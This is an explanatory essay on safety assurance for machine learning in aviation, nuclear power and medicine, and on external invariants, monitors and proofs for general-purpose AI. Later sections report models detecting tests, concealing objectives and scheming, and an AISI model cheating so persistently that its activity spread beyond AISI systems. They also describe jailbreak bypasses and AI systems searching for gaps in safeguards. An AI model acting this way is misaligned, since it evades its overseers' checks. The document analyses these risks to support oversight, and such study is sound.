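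EASA (2026) has published a draft of further technical guidance that extends to advanced automation, in which the human may be far away or absent, and to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Consultation on the draft ended on 12 August.

EASA will approve much less than it is exploring. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it will initially accept learned components only if they contain no software or hardware at Level A or B, the two most demanding levels of development assurance, and only if the developer trained them by supervised learning before installation. Applicants must supply *learning assurance*, evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the training process. They document where the data came from, test the network on separate data, and put a limit on how much worse it could perform on new inputs. Statistical certification restricts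 how tight that limit can be. With a million images, Levy and Perl's margin could not support a claim better than about one error in 660. That may be enough for a component that gives advice, but it is far too weak for one that could crash the aeroplane.

The standard that the United States and Europe hope to use has the same limit. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, are drafting it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the drafting committee, states that nobody may use the standard if the hazard analysis requires anything above Level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft.

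Level C corresponds to failures that are "major" at worst, which should not kill anyone. The committee justifies the cap on the grounds that the technology is new. The cap is also roughly the limit of what testing can demonstrate. By the rule of three, a tester needs 3,000 failure-free hours to support the limit for minor failures and 300,000 for major ones. Rushby considers 100,000 hours feasible for an aircraft type, a third of what major failures require, though simulation could make up some of the difference.

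The learned component's record is given some weight, but the cap on hazard severity limits the harm regardless of that record. The crew and the other systems must be able to cope when the network is wrong. This protection depends on classifying the hazard correctly. Boeing classed unwanted activation of MCAS as major, so a learned component doing the same job could have formally met the cap.

The FAA started with individual projects and has left detailed rules for later. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* tells developers to use existing aviation requirements unless these prove inadequate, and to begin with low-risk uses. It distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed once installed, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service and needs different assurance methods. It also warns against describing AI as a colleague, since a pilot cannot reason with it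 and the designer remains responsible for what it does.

One of the first projects was a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. It uses a small neural network in place of a calculation that would take much more computing power. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, explain that the company chose the function because a mistake would do little harm. It is a Level D function, and the pilot decides whether to take the advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its training data, the conditions it was meant for and its test results, and they agreed on what evidence would be enough. The FAA did not relax the requirements on the grounds that the network was only a small part of a larger system.

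The two regulators disagree about what that evidence should be. The joint standard concentrates on how developers train and check the network. The FAA is uneasy about this and wants evidence about the finished product, including how closely its outputs match the right answers, how large an error to expect on new inputs, how much a small disturbance changes the result, and whether the data cover every valid input. This reverses the FAA's approach to conventional software, where it accepts evidence about the process because nobody can measure a credible failure rate. It asks for measurements of a network because evidence about the process is less useful for predicting how the network will behave.

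Neither EASA nor the FAA requires a conventional monitor. EASA expects extra safety measures where engineers cannot fully explain how a network works, and a monitor could be one of them, but Bezzecchi and colleagues list runtime monitors among the methods still "being explored". Slides by the FAA (2024) list run-time assurance under supporting research.

### Nuclear power: keep the protection system conventional

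In September 2024 the NRC, ONR and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published joint principles for developing AI systems in nuclear applications. The principles distinguish uses by how independently the AI acts and how serious the consequences of a failure would be. They add no legal requirements. Their main advice is to follow established nuclear engineering practice by assuming that the AI can fail and designing the rest of the system to tolerate the failure. One reason is that nobody yet has a trusted way to calculate how often a machine-learning component in a plant will fail.

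ONR had already commissioned studies of how well its safety assessment principles could be applied to machine learning. The principles do not prescribe methods, so most of them apply to a neural network as readily as to a pump, but producing the evidence is harder. For software in a safety system, ONR expects two separate arguments. The developers must show excellence in production, meaning that they followed suitable standards at every stage. People independent of the developers must then examine and test the finished product. Standards for training a network are still immature, which weakens the first argument, and the second cannot properly replace it because ONR expects both.

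An owner who nevertheless wanted a network to decide when to shut a reactor down would have to show that it was reliable. Simulated emergencies could support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, but only if they resembled real ones, and a network may behave unpredictably in an emergency that the simulations leave out. A conventional trip, which compares a pressure reading with a fixed limit, avoids this problem and works well, so the owner would gain very little by making the harder case for a network. No American, British or Canadian power reactor is known to rely on machine learning for its emergency shutdown.

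Most uses of machine learning in the nuclear industry are further from the reactor. The Diablo Canyon plant in California began introducing generative AI in 2024 to help its staff search technical documents. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency ran a pilot in which they discussed possible uses with developers before anyone applied for permission. One possible use was a robot working in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material. Mechanical stops and a limit on the robot's force could keep it from breaking the cabinet, whatever its software had learned.

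The pilot's other subject, the structural integrity of plant, is more worrying. A reactor vessel has no backup, so its safety case relies on inspectors finding cracks in time. If a program that looks for cracks in inspection data missed one and nobody else examined the data, that safeguard would fail, even though the program has no control over the reactor. A rule that only kept AI out of the protection system would not prevent this, so the operator has to check what each decision depends on.

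### Medicine: measured accuracy, and usually a doctor

The FDA reviews machine-learning software under the same laws as other medical devices. Its public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in mid-2025, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Makers brought most of the listed devices to market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The main evidence is usually the software's accuracy on patients' images or records, measured against experts' readings or another reference.

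In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reviewing them. In the trial that Abràmoff and colleagues published that year, it detected about 87% of patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of those who did not. If 200 of every 1,000 patients have disease that severe, the software misses about 26 of them and sends about 74 other people for an unnecessary examination.

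No aviation regulator would let a flight-control computer miss 13% of dangerous conditions. The same miss rate can be reasonable for a diabetic eye test, because many people with diabetes skip their visit to a specialist and so have no chance of an early diagnosis. The disease also usually progresses slowly, so if the software misses a case this year, it may catch it next year. But it may also miss the case again, since whatever made the damage hard to detect may still be there.

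Many other devices leave a doctor between the software and the patient. Some programs look for signs of a stroke in brain scans and alert a specialist, while the scan keeps its place in the normal queue. If the program misses the stroke, the patient waits no longer than they would have without it. The normal queue therefore limits the harm from outside the software, and the FDA doesn't need a separate monitor. This limit weakens if radiologists become less careful with scans that set off no alert, much as the Therac-25's operators stopped worrying about its error messages.

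Under American law, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a doctor can check its advice. Some software that advises health professionals is exempt from FDA review if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its advice and it does not analyse medical images. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance for developers, including for some programs that offer only one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. This safeguard depends on busy doctors actually examining the reasons for the advice.

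Medicine is also more willing than aviation to let learned software change after approval. A 2022 law lets makers submit a *predetermined change control plan* and later make the changes it describes without a new application for each. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan lists the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a maker might plan to retrain a program for a new model of scanner and promise to release the new version only if it still finds at least 88% of tumours.

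Such a plan limits what the maker may change by setting a test score that each new version must reach, but a version can reach it by luck. Suppose a maker trains ten new versions, each of which truly finds 85% of tumours, and tests each on a different group of 200 patients with cancer. The best of the ten will score about 89% on average, and so will usually pass, though it is no better than the rest. A careful plan would therefore require the maker to test the chosen version again on patients whose results were not used to choose it.

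The FDA has been paying closer attention to how devices perform in use. Its draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI devices from the choice of training data to monitoring after sale, and in September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure their performance in ordinary practice. Generative AI is harder for the agency to evaluate, because a program that writes free text may give a different answer each time, and there may be no single right answer to score it against. An advisory committee discussed generative AI devices in November 2024 and met again a year later to consider chatbots for mental health. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health by the second meeting.

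| | Uses admitted | Evidence about the learned part | What limits the harm from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Mainly advice and assistance, up to Level C | Training records and measured performance | Crew and other systems that can cope with a failure; a monitor is optional |
| Nuclear power | Mainly analysis, inspection and office work | A safety case, with little reliance on a failure rate | A conventional protection system |
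| Medicine | More than 1,200 devices, mostly for reading images | Measured accuracy | Usually a doctor, sometimes only a later test |

Only medicine accepts the machine-learning component's own performance record as the main evidence, and it has better reasons to do so than aviation or nuclear power. The FDA tolerates errors in several patients out of every hundred, a rate that a trial of a few hundred people can measure, while a reactor's owner may wait decades for the first emergency that requires the safety system to act. Each medical mistake also harms only one patient. However, hospitals may all use the same program, and a type of cancer it fails to detect would then be missed everywhere it is installed, rather than in one clinic as with a single doctor's blind spot.

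### Guards around components that nobody understands

Bloomfield and Rushby think regulators should rely on the test record as little as possible. Under their dependability perspective, engineers would assume nothing about how a neural network behaves and use conventional software to check each of its actions. In a 2025 paper, they describe this as a choice between making AI safe and using AI safely, and they want governments to require external monitoring in high-risk applications.

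The clearest example of a simple guard is for an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems can track the aircraft and turn it back at the boundary, so safety doesn't depend on how well the AI flies inside it. Designers can sometimes change the job to make a simple guard possible. For example, running a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track instead of a shared road almost removes the need for AI to recognise pedestrians.

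The argument is strong where checking an action is easier than choosing it. But engineers who give a network no credit may reject one that would save lives. IDx-DR has no conventional guard that could check its diagnosis, so requiring one would have kept it off the market.

### When the guard also has to see

A self-driving car keeps an internal map of the objects around it. A conventional guard can check whether the next manoeuvre would hit anything on that map, but if the network that built the map missed a pedestrian, the guard will allow a path straight through them. To catch the mistake, the guard would need its own way of finding pedestrians, and nobody knows how to write that as a short, checkable program. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves raise this objection, which is the most serious one to their approach.

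The required reliability makes the problem worse. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public will expect driverless cars to be at least 100 times safer. At an average of 25 miles an hour, cars that safe would have about 2.5 fatal accidents per billion hours, which is close to the limit for a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner.

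A crash in Arizona on 18 March 2018 shows how perception can fail even when the sensors work. A self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system classed her as a vehicle. The label then switched between "vehicle" and "other", before changing to "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again. Because the label kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path.

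A cruder guard might have done better, since a car can brake for a solid object without identifying it. Uber's adapted Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it while its own system was driving. Bloomfield and Rushby accept such braking as a last line of defence but do not think it is enough. They cite American Automobile Association tests in which current systems gave some protection against hitting the car in front but none against sideways collisions at junctions. A guard that braked for every uncertain object would also cause rear-end crashes. Others reply that a guard need not recognise every kind of accident, because in the last second the car can only brake or swerve.

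Another option is to add a second network with different sensors and different training data. Some scenes are hard for any system to interpret, so the two networks may still fail together, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore call it naive to treat the failures as independent and multiply their rates, which would mean that two networks that each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 would both miss the same one only once in 100 million. They would still include the second network because it would handle many errors smoothly, so the crude emergency brake would rarely have to act. Similarly, reactors have an intermediate system that corrects many disturbances before they require a full shutdown.

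The FAA has funded research into what a much more critical use would require. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) consider a hypothetical system that keeps an aeroplane on the runway centre line after landing. Neural networks use images from cameras on the nose and both wings to estimate how far the aeroplane has strayed and which way it is pointing. To test their method on a hard case, they assume that the system is Level A, the level that EASA and the draft standard exclude. The method builds an argument from three claims: that the specified behaviour is what the aeroplane needs, that the software does what the specification says, and that anything extra in the software is harmless. The argument also places requirements on the conventional flight computer that receives the estimates. They consider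 the results promising but say that more work is needed, and the study is not FAA policy.

The runway example also shows the limits of an independent check on perception. The centre line does not move, so engineers can know its position in advance. A radio beam marks it at many airports, and elsewhere a satellite receiver and a surveyed map could at least show that the network was steering towards the grass. But neither method would detect a lorry that had strayed onto the runway.

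## Applying the argument to general-purpose AI

A system that keeps an aeroplane on a runway has one job, so engineers can list many of the ways it could go wrong. General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no fixed job. People use the same model to write poems, ask about medicines and, when it works as an *agent* that operates other software, change databases and make payments. Applied to these models, the case for invariants has two premises and a conclusion:

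1. Some of their failures would be irrecoverable.
2. Tests cannot show that those failures are rare enough.
3. Safety should therefore rest on invariants that something outside the model enforces.

Both premises hold for some uses of AI and not for others. The conclusion also depends on somebody being able to state the right condition precisely enough for software or hardware to enforce it.

### Which failures nobody could undo

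Whether a failure is irrecoverable often depends on factors outside the model. An agent that deletes a company's database does far less damage if the company keeps a backup that the agent has no permission to change.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) addresses much larger harms, such as people losing control of advanced AI. Nobody could reverse such a loss, so Navaie puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a system is safe, and wants stronger evidence the more severe and irreversible the possible failure. But Navaie treats aviation's limit of one in a billion only as an analogy. Aviation regulators had accident rates to start from, but AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, no settled list of failures and no stable behaviour to measure.

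Some people regard the worst of these outcomes as infinitely bad. That makes calculating risk useless, because even a tiny chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) notice this problem in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and suggest avoiding it with the British test of what is reasonably practicable. But the test doesn't work unless somebody first puts a finite value on the harm, since no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit.

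### What tests of AI can rule out

The $3/t$ bound applies to AI as it does to aircraft software, but a popular AI model accumulates use much faster than an aeroplane. A chatbot that answers a billion prompts a day would need only three days to complete the 3 billion failure-free trials that support a claim of one failure in a billion. But somebody would have to notice every harmful answer. Developers also replace their models every few months, and the old model's record may not apply to the new one.

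A clean record is useful only if future use resembles the past. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators can rely on crash tests because physics connects the test to the road. A car that protects its occupants at 56 km/h should also protect them at 40 km/h, when it has about half the energy. There is no comparable theory for predicting an AI system's response to one prompt from its response to another. In the paper's hypothetical example, a regulator tests a talking toy with requests, and all the dangerous ones happen to contain the word "help". A toy that had learned only to refuse requests containing that word would get full marks, but it would still answer a dangerous request that didn't contain it.

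They make the same argument about drugs, where it is less convincing. Doctors often don't know why a drug works, and trial results apply to future patients mainly because those patients resemble the people in the trial. Developers can similarly test a model on a random sample of real requests and learn how often it goes wrong on requests of that kind. The sample is less informative about people who want to cause harm, because they choose unusual requests.

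Unlike a car, an AI model can also detect that it is being tested. In research that Seth and Sankarapu cite, models from several companies distinguished tests from real use. A model that can tell the two apart won't necessarily behave differently in them. But suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests without a failure, and the model shows signs of detecting the test in 900 of them. If the developer trusts only the other 100, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about one in 330 to about one in 33. Even those 100 may be unreliable, because a model could detect a test without showing it.

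In their main argument, published in May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu consider the extreme case of this problem, where clean test results cannot distinguish a model that conceals an objective from one that has none. In that case, an observer who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden objective should still think so after a million clean tests.

This is decisive only if the concealment is perfect. If a model revealed its hidden objective in one of every 1,000 tests on average, 3,000 tests would have a 95% chance of exposing it. Nobody knows how well current models could conceal an objective, so nobody can say how much confidence a clean test record justifies. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if testers routinely caught hidden objectives before release without examining the model's internals.

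Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile* if outsiders cannot reproduce the check, or if the claim is stronger than the evidence supports. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks, and found that many call for assurances that outside testers cannot verify. Under California's law SB 53, for example, developers must describe how they assessed catastrophic risks, but need no outside audit before release. They rated Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, highest because most of its claims concern things that tests can measure, such as bias. The ratings depend partly on judgement, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text.

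Defenders of testing can answer that regulators of aircraft and medical devices also accept probabilities. Seth and Sankarapu concede that this works partly because physics or chemistry limits those products. Their concession also weakens the case for copying aviation's invariants. Engineers can apply the single-failure rule because they can list an aeroplane's parts and work out what happens when each one fails, but nobody can make such a list for a large AI model. An invariant for AI therefore has to apply to something engineers understand, such as the ordinary software through which the model acts.

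### Looking inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu instead propose adding evidence from the model's internal workings. One method is a *linear probe*, a simple statistical classifier for detecting a pattern in the numbers a model computes. In research they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also cite a blind contest in which teams with tools for examining a model's internals did better at uncovering its hidden objective than a team without access to the model's data.

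These results are promising, but a probe that misses up to 5% of deceptive answers does not enforce an invariant. If deception were rare, most of its alarms would also be false. For example, if one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a million answers would include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would flag nearly all of those and about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. Seth and Sankarapu add that a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe without making it any safer. They therefore want probes to agree with two other kinds of internal evidence, and propose a voluntary trial before any law requires them.

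### Limits outside the model

Developers can limit what a model can do even if they don't know what it is trying to do. The most direct way is to remove an ability, for instance by training the model on computers with no live internet access. Where people need the ability, developers can delay any irreversible action so that someone has time to stop it.

| Limit | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
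|---|---|---|
| The agent's account can read a live database but not change it | The agent deletes or alters records | The agent misreports them to somebody who can |
| The bank holds every payment for ten minutes | A payment becomes final before anyone can check it | The checker approves a bad payment |
| The agent's account cannot reach the backup | The company permanently loses everything it has copied | The company loses work done since the last copy |
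| Training takes place without live internet access | The model contacts outside computers during training | The model causes harm after release |

Each of these limits, if it works, applies however badly the model behaves. A backup is easy to keep, but an agent that can't change a database is no use to someone who wants the database changed. A developer who trains a model without internet access may still release it with access, because customers want it. Limits that block an action therefore suit actions that users seldom or never need, much as an interlock suits an X-ray beam that no patient should receive.

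### Seven rules for an agent that makes payments

Public ledgers such as those behind Bitcoin and Ethereum record transactions that nobody can reverse once they are final. Yin (2026), in *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, describes an agent that carries out such transactions from requests in ordinary language. The agent must first show the user a particular transaction, $\tau$. Yin's guarantee is that the effect on the ledger is then

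$$\text{either nothing, or } \tau \text{ exactly once.}$$

Yin derives seven rules by asking how a session could break this guarantee.

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Create no signing key until somebody confirms the transaction on display | A transaction that nobody has seen |
| Check the balance on the ledger itself just before signing | A transaction altered to fit a balance that has changed |
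| If the outcome is unclear, report it as uncertain rather than failed | A retry of a payment that went through |
| Report success only when the transaction appears on the ledger | A false report of success |
| Let automated callers use only the tools they have permission for | A transaction by a caller with no right to make it |
| Retry only after checking that the first attempt had no effect | A second payment by the agent |
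| Treat identical requests within 30 seconds as one request | A second payment because a message arrived twice |

Before Yin introduced the rule on retries, the agent had repeated a swap of 200 USDT (digital tokens worth about a dollar each) because the system wrongly reported that the first attempt had failed.

Yin proves that the rules together provide the guarantee, even if the AI model picks the wrong transaction or calls its tools repeatedly. The proof assumes that the code enforcing the rules is correct and nothing can bypass it, that the signing keys are safe, that the ledger's recent history stays fixed, and that the servers reporting on it are honest. For a time the code was wrong, because a mistake in converting data made it treat some unconfirmed requests as confirmed. The rule itself was sound, unlike at Warsaw, where the A320's software correctly followed an unsuitable rule.

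The guarantee does not cover whether $\tau$ is what the user wanted. Yin thinks a person can check that in a fraction of a second, but users may come to approve transactions automatically, just as the Therac-25's operators learned to press "P" without thinking. When the agent runs unattended, nobody looks at the transaction, and the software checks only that the agent is allowed to use that kind of tool. An agent asked to send one unit could send ten without breaking any of the seven rules. Yin suggests adding limits on amounts and recipients, which would close much of this gap. A series of transactions can also stop halfway and leave the user holding something they never wanted.

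### Why 82% is not an invariant

Yin tested the system by writing 60 requests designed to provoke known kinds of failure and comparing agents with and without the safeguards. Each agent's score is the share of requests it handled acceptably.

| AI model | With the safeguards | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 81.7% | 10.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 86.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.0% | 56.7% |

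The safeguards made little difference to Gemini because, even without them, it declined to use the payment tools for 46 of the 60 requests. A developer who tested only one model could therefore report a large benefit or almost none, depending on the model. A fourth model was too slow to complete enough cases for a fair comparison.

The large differences for Claude and MiniMax probably overstate the safeguards' benefit. In the runs without safeguards, Yin recorded only the model's first response and never carried out the action, so the model could not see a result and reconsider. The scoring also favoured caution, because any refusal, preview or question counted as a success when a request should not have gone through. An agent that refused almost everything could score well, and Yin did not measure how often the safeguards obstruct ordinary payments.

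With Claude, 11 of the 60 cases still failed. A failure does not necessarily mean that the system broke one of the seven rules, because an agent can misunderstand a request and then do exactly what it showed the user. The score measures how the model and the safeguards behaved together on a sample of requests, so it is behavioural assurance. Even 60 out of 60 would show only that the failure rate on similar requests is below about one in 20. Yin's guarantee is an invariant, so it has no pass rate. The evidence for it is the proof and whatever inspection shows that the code matches the proof. A single real breach would show that either the proof or the inspection is wrong.

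The test was also too coarse to show whether particular rules worked. When Yin switched off the balance check or the check on reports of success, the scores of these three models moved by less than four percentage points. Yin tested the other five rules separately by running the code for each on 20 cases, and most or all of the cases failed when the rule was switched off. This is better evidence that the rules matter, although Yin wrote those tests alongside the code.

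### Harms without a clear boundary

A program can check a payment's amount and recipient against set limits, but bad advice has no similar features to check. The same sentence about a dose of medicine may help one patient and harm another, and a manipulative message may contain only true statements. Restricting the model's tools doesn't prevent this harm either, because it comes from a person believing what the model says and acting on it.

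Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not just practical. Young proves that even simplified versions of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, which means that nobody knows how to solve every case efficiently. Stanovsky and colleagues cite a similar result for the seemingly trivial question of whether a language model will always begin a sentence with a capital letter.

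The capital-letter example also shows why it helps to enforce a rule from outside the model. A short program can capitalise the start of each sentence without anyone analysing the model. This works because the rule concerns letters. But no short program can recognise misleading advice, and a second AI model used to detect it would need assurance of its own.

Developers therefore rely heavily on training models to refuse harmful requests and on filters that block harmful answers. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, describes tests by its AI Security Institute (AISI). Every system AISI had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, but the time testers needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. This improvement will deter many people, but the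 safeguards are not invariants, because testers can still bypass them within hours.

Stanovsky and colleagues would require human approval wherever a high-risk system uses deep learning. This can work well for payments, where the approver can compare a figure with an invoice. It works less well for advice, because the person approving it may be the one it misleads. A company could set a clearer rule by forbidding its model to discuss medicine at all, but people who cannot get to a doctor would lose a source of help. Somebody has to weigh the benefits of such advice against its risks, much as the FDA does with drugs.

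### Systems that search for gaps

A capable AI system may, in effect, search for a way around a safeguard that blocks its goal, which a stuck valve never does. Suppose that safeguards block 999 of the 1,000 ways to take a forbidden action. A random fault would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the unblocked one, but a system that tried each way in turn would succeed by the thousandth attempt. Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards would also understate the risk if the system could wait until both were weak.

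AISI describes a real case of this in a cyber-security test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that its activity spread beyond AISI's systems and set off a security alert, although it did no damage.

Engineering rules are usually written for people who want the product to be safe. An engineer who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably design one that met every written standard. Rules that work well for honest designers may therefore work badly for an AI system looking for exceptions, or for the designs it produces.

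This objection is much stronger against a long list of forbidden actions than against removing an ability. A model can search for an action missing from the list, but it cannot make a payment if its computer has no connection to the bank. Developers still have to find every connection, just as Schneider's proof about monitors assumes that the monitor observes every relevant step. A few simple limits are easier to check for gaps than many complicated ones. Where no simple limit exists, developers have to keep monitoring the model. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, concludes that safety increasingly depends on being able to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards.

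### Proofs about programs and about the world

A mathematical proof could in principle cover every action open to a system, including actions nobody thought to test. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining three components. A *safety specification* states formally what must not happen, a *world model* describes how actions affect the surroundings, and a *verifier* checks that the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model.

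*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but this couldn't prove that the landing would succeed, because a faulty transistor could still have ruined it. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed, with software responsible for about a fifth of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

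Dickson also thinks the most serious AI threats are too complex to model. For example, to predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, scientists would need an impossibly detailed measurement of the person's body, and would then have to simulate years of that body's life. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that an incomplete model can still support a guarantee, as long as everything it states is true. To prove that a car will stop before a wall, for example, engineers need to know only the minimum grip of its tyres, not the exact grip at every moment. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of failure rather than a promise of perfect safety. If the world stops matching the model, a monitor can switch to a simpler backup controller, as in Simplex.

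The same reply applies to the virus. Scientists would check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and refuse to manufacture the DNA if one could. This check needs far less information than predicting an illness by simulating a body, though it is still beyond current science. The rule would also block some useful gene therapies and would not cover diseases of crops or livestock, so its value depends on choosing the right property to prove.

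This is the central objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof based on a world model moves the problem to whether the model matches reality, and would prefer to study the threats directly. Supporters can reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least puts them where other people can examine them. That is an advantage, but a visible assumption can still be wrong. The A320's landing logic at Warsaw was written down and met its specification, so a proof would only have confirmed that the computers delayed the spoilers as specified.

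Writing proofs is becoming much less of an obstacle. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reported that AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems for computer-checked proof, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year, and AI systems have since written far longer proofs. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but much less with modelling the world and stating what is safe. Each miniF2F problem comes with an exact statement of what to prove. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI system to do no serious harm, and a proof checker cannot detect whether a proposed definition leaves something out.

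*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the method is a poor fit for chatbots and recommends it for systems that science already describes well, such as electrical grids. The method should be most useful for properties that are entirely digital. For example, engineers could try to prove that Yin's program never creates a signing key without a confirmation, though this wouldn't show that users read what they confirm. Attempting the proof would have exposed the mistake that let unconfirmed requests through, if the proof had to cover the data conversion.

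### Safety cases without the safety engineering

AI companies and government institutes have begun to write safety cases for advanced models, and often justify the idea by pointing to its use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, object that these documents leave out most of the method used in those industries. There, engineers develop a safety case alongside the design and record how they removed or reduced each hazard. In AI, a safety case is usually written after a model is finished, to argue that testers have found nothing dangerous enough to prevent its release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, not because aeroplanes didn't crash during tests.

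They warn that this could lead to "paper safety", in which a company uses a document to approve a decision it has already made. Independent checks would make that less likely, but they seem to be rare in AI safety research. In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an outside replication or audit of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28%.

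The criticism is fair where developers rely on aviation's reputation, but it is less clear that better engineering practice would solve the problem. Feakins and colleagues want developers to log hazards, record what they did about each one from the start of training, and state which risks remain. That would expose careless decisions and make known dangers harder to forget. But an aircraft engineer can calculate how a thicker part changes the stress on an engine, whereas an AI developer who changes the training data usually has to test the model to find out the effect.

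They cite work by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In that work, a training method reduced *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. A rate just under 1% is still nearly ten million times one in a billion, though the two figures do not measure the same kind of event. The 1% figure also comes from tests, so a developer could follow every step of the older industries' method and still depend on results from a model that may have known it was being tested.
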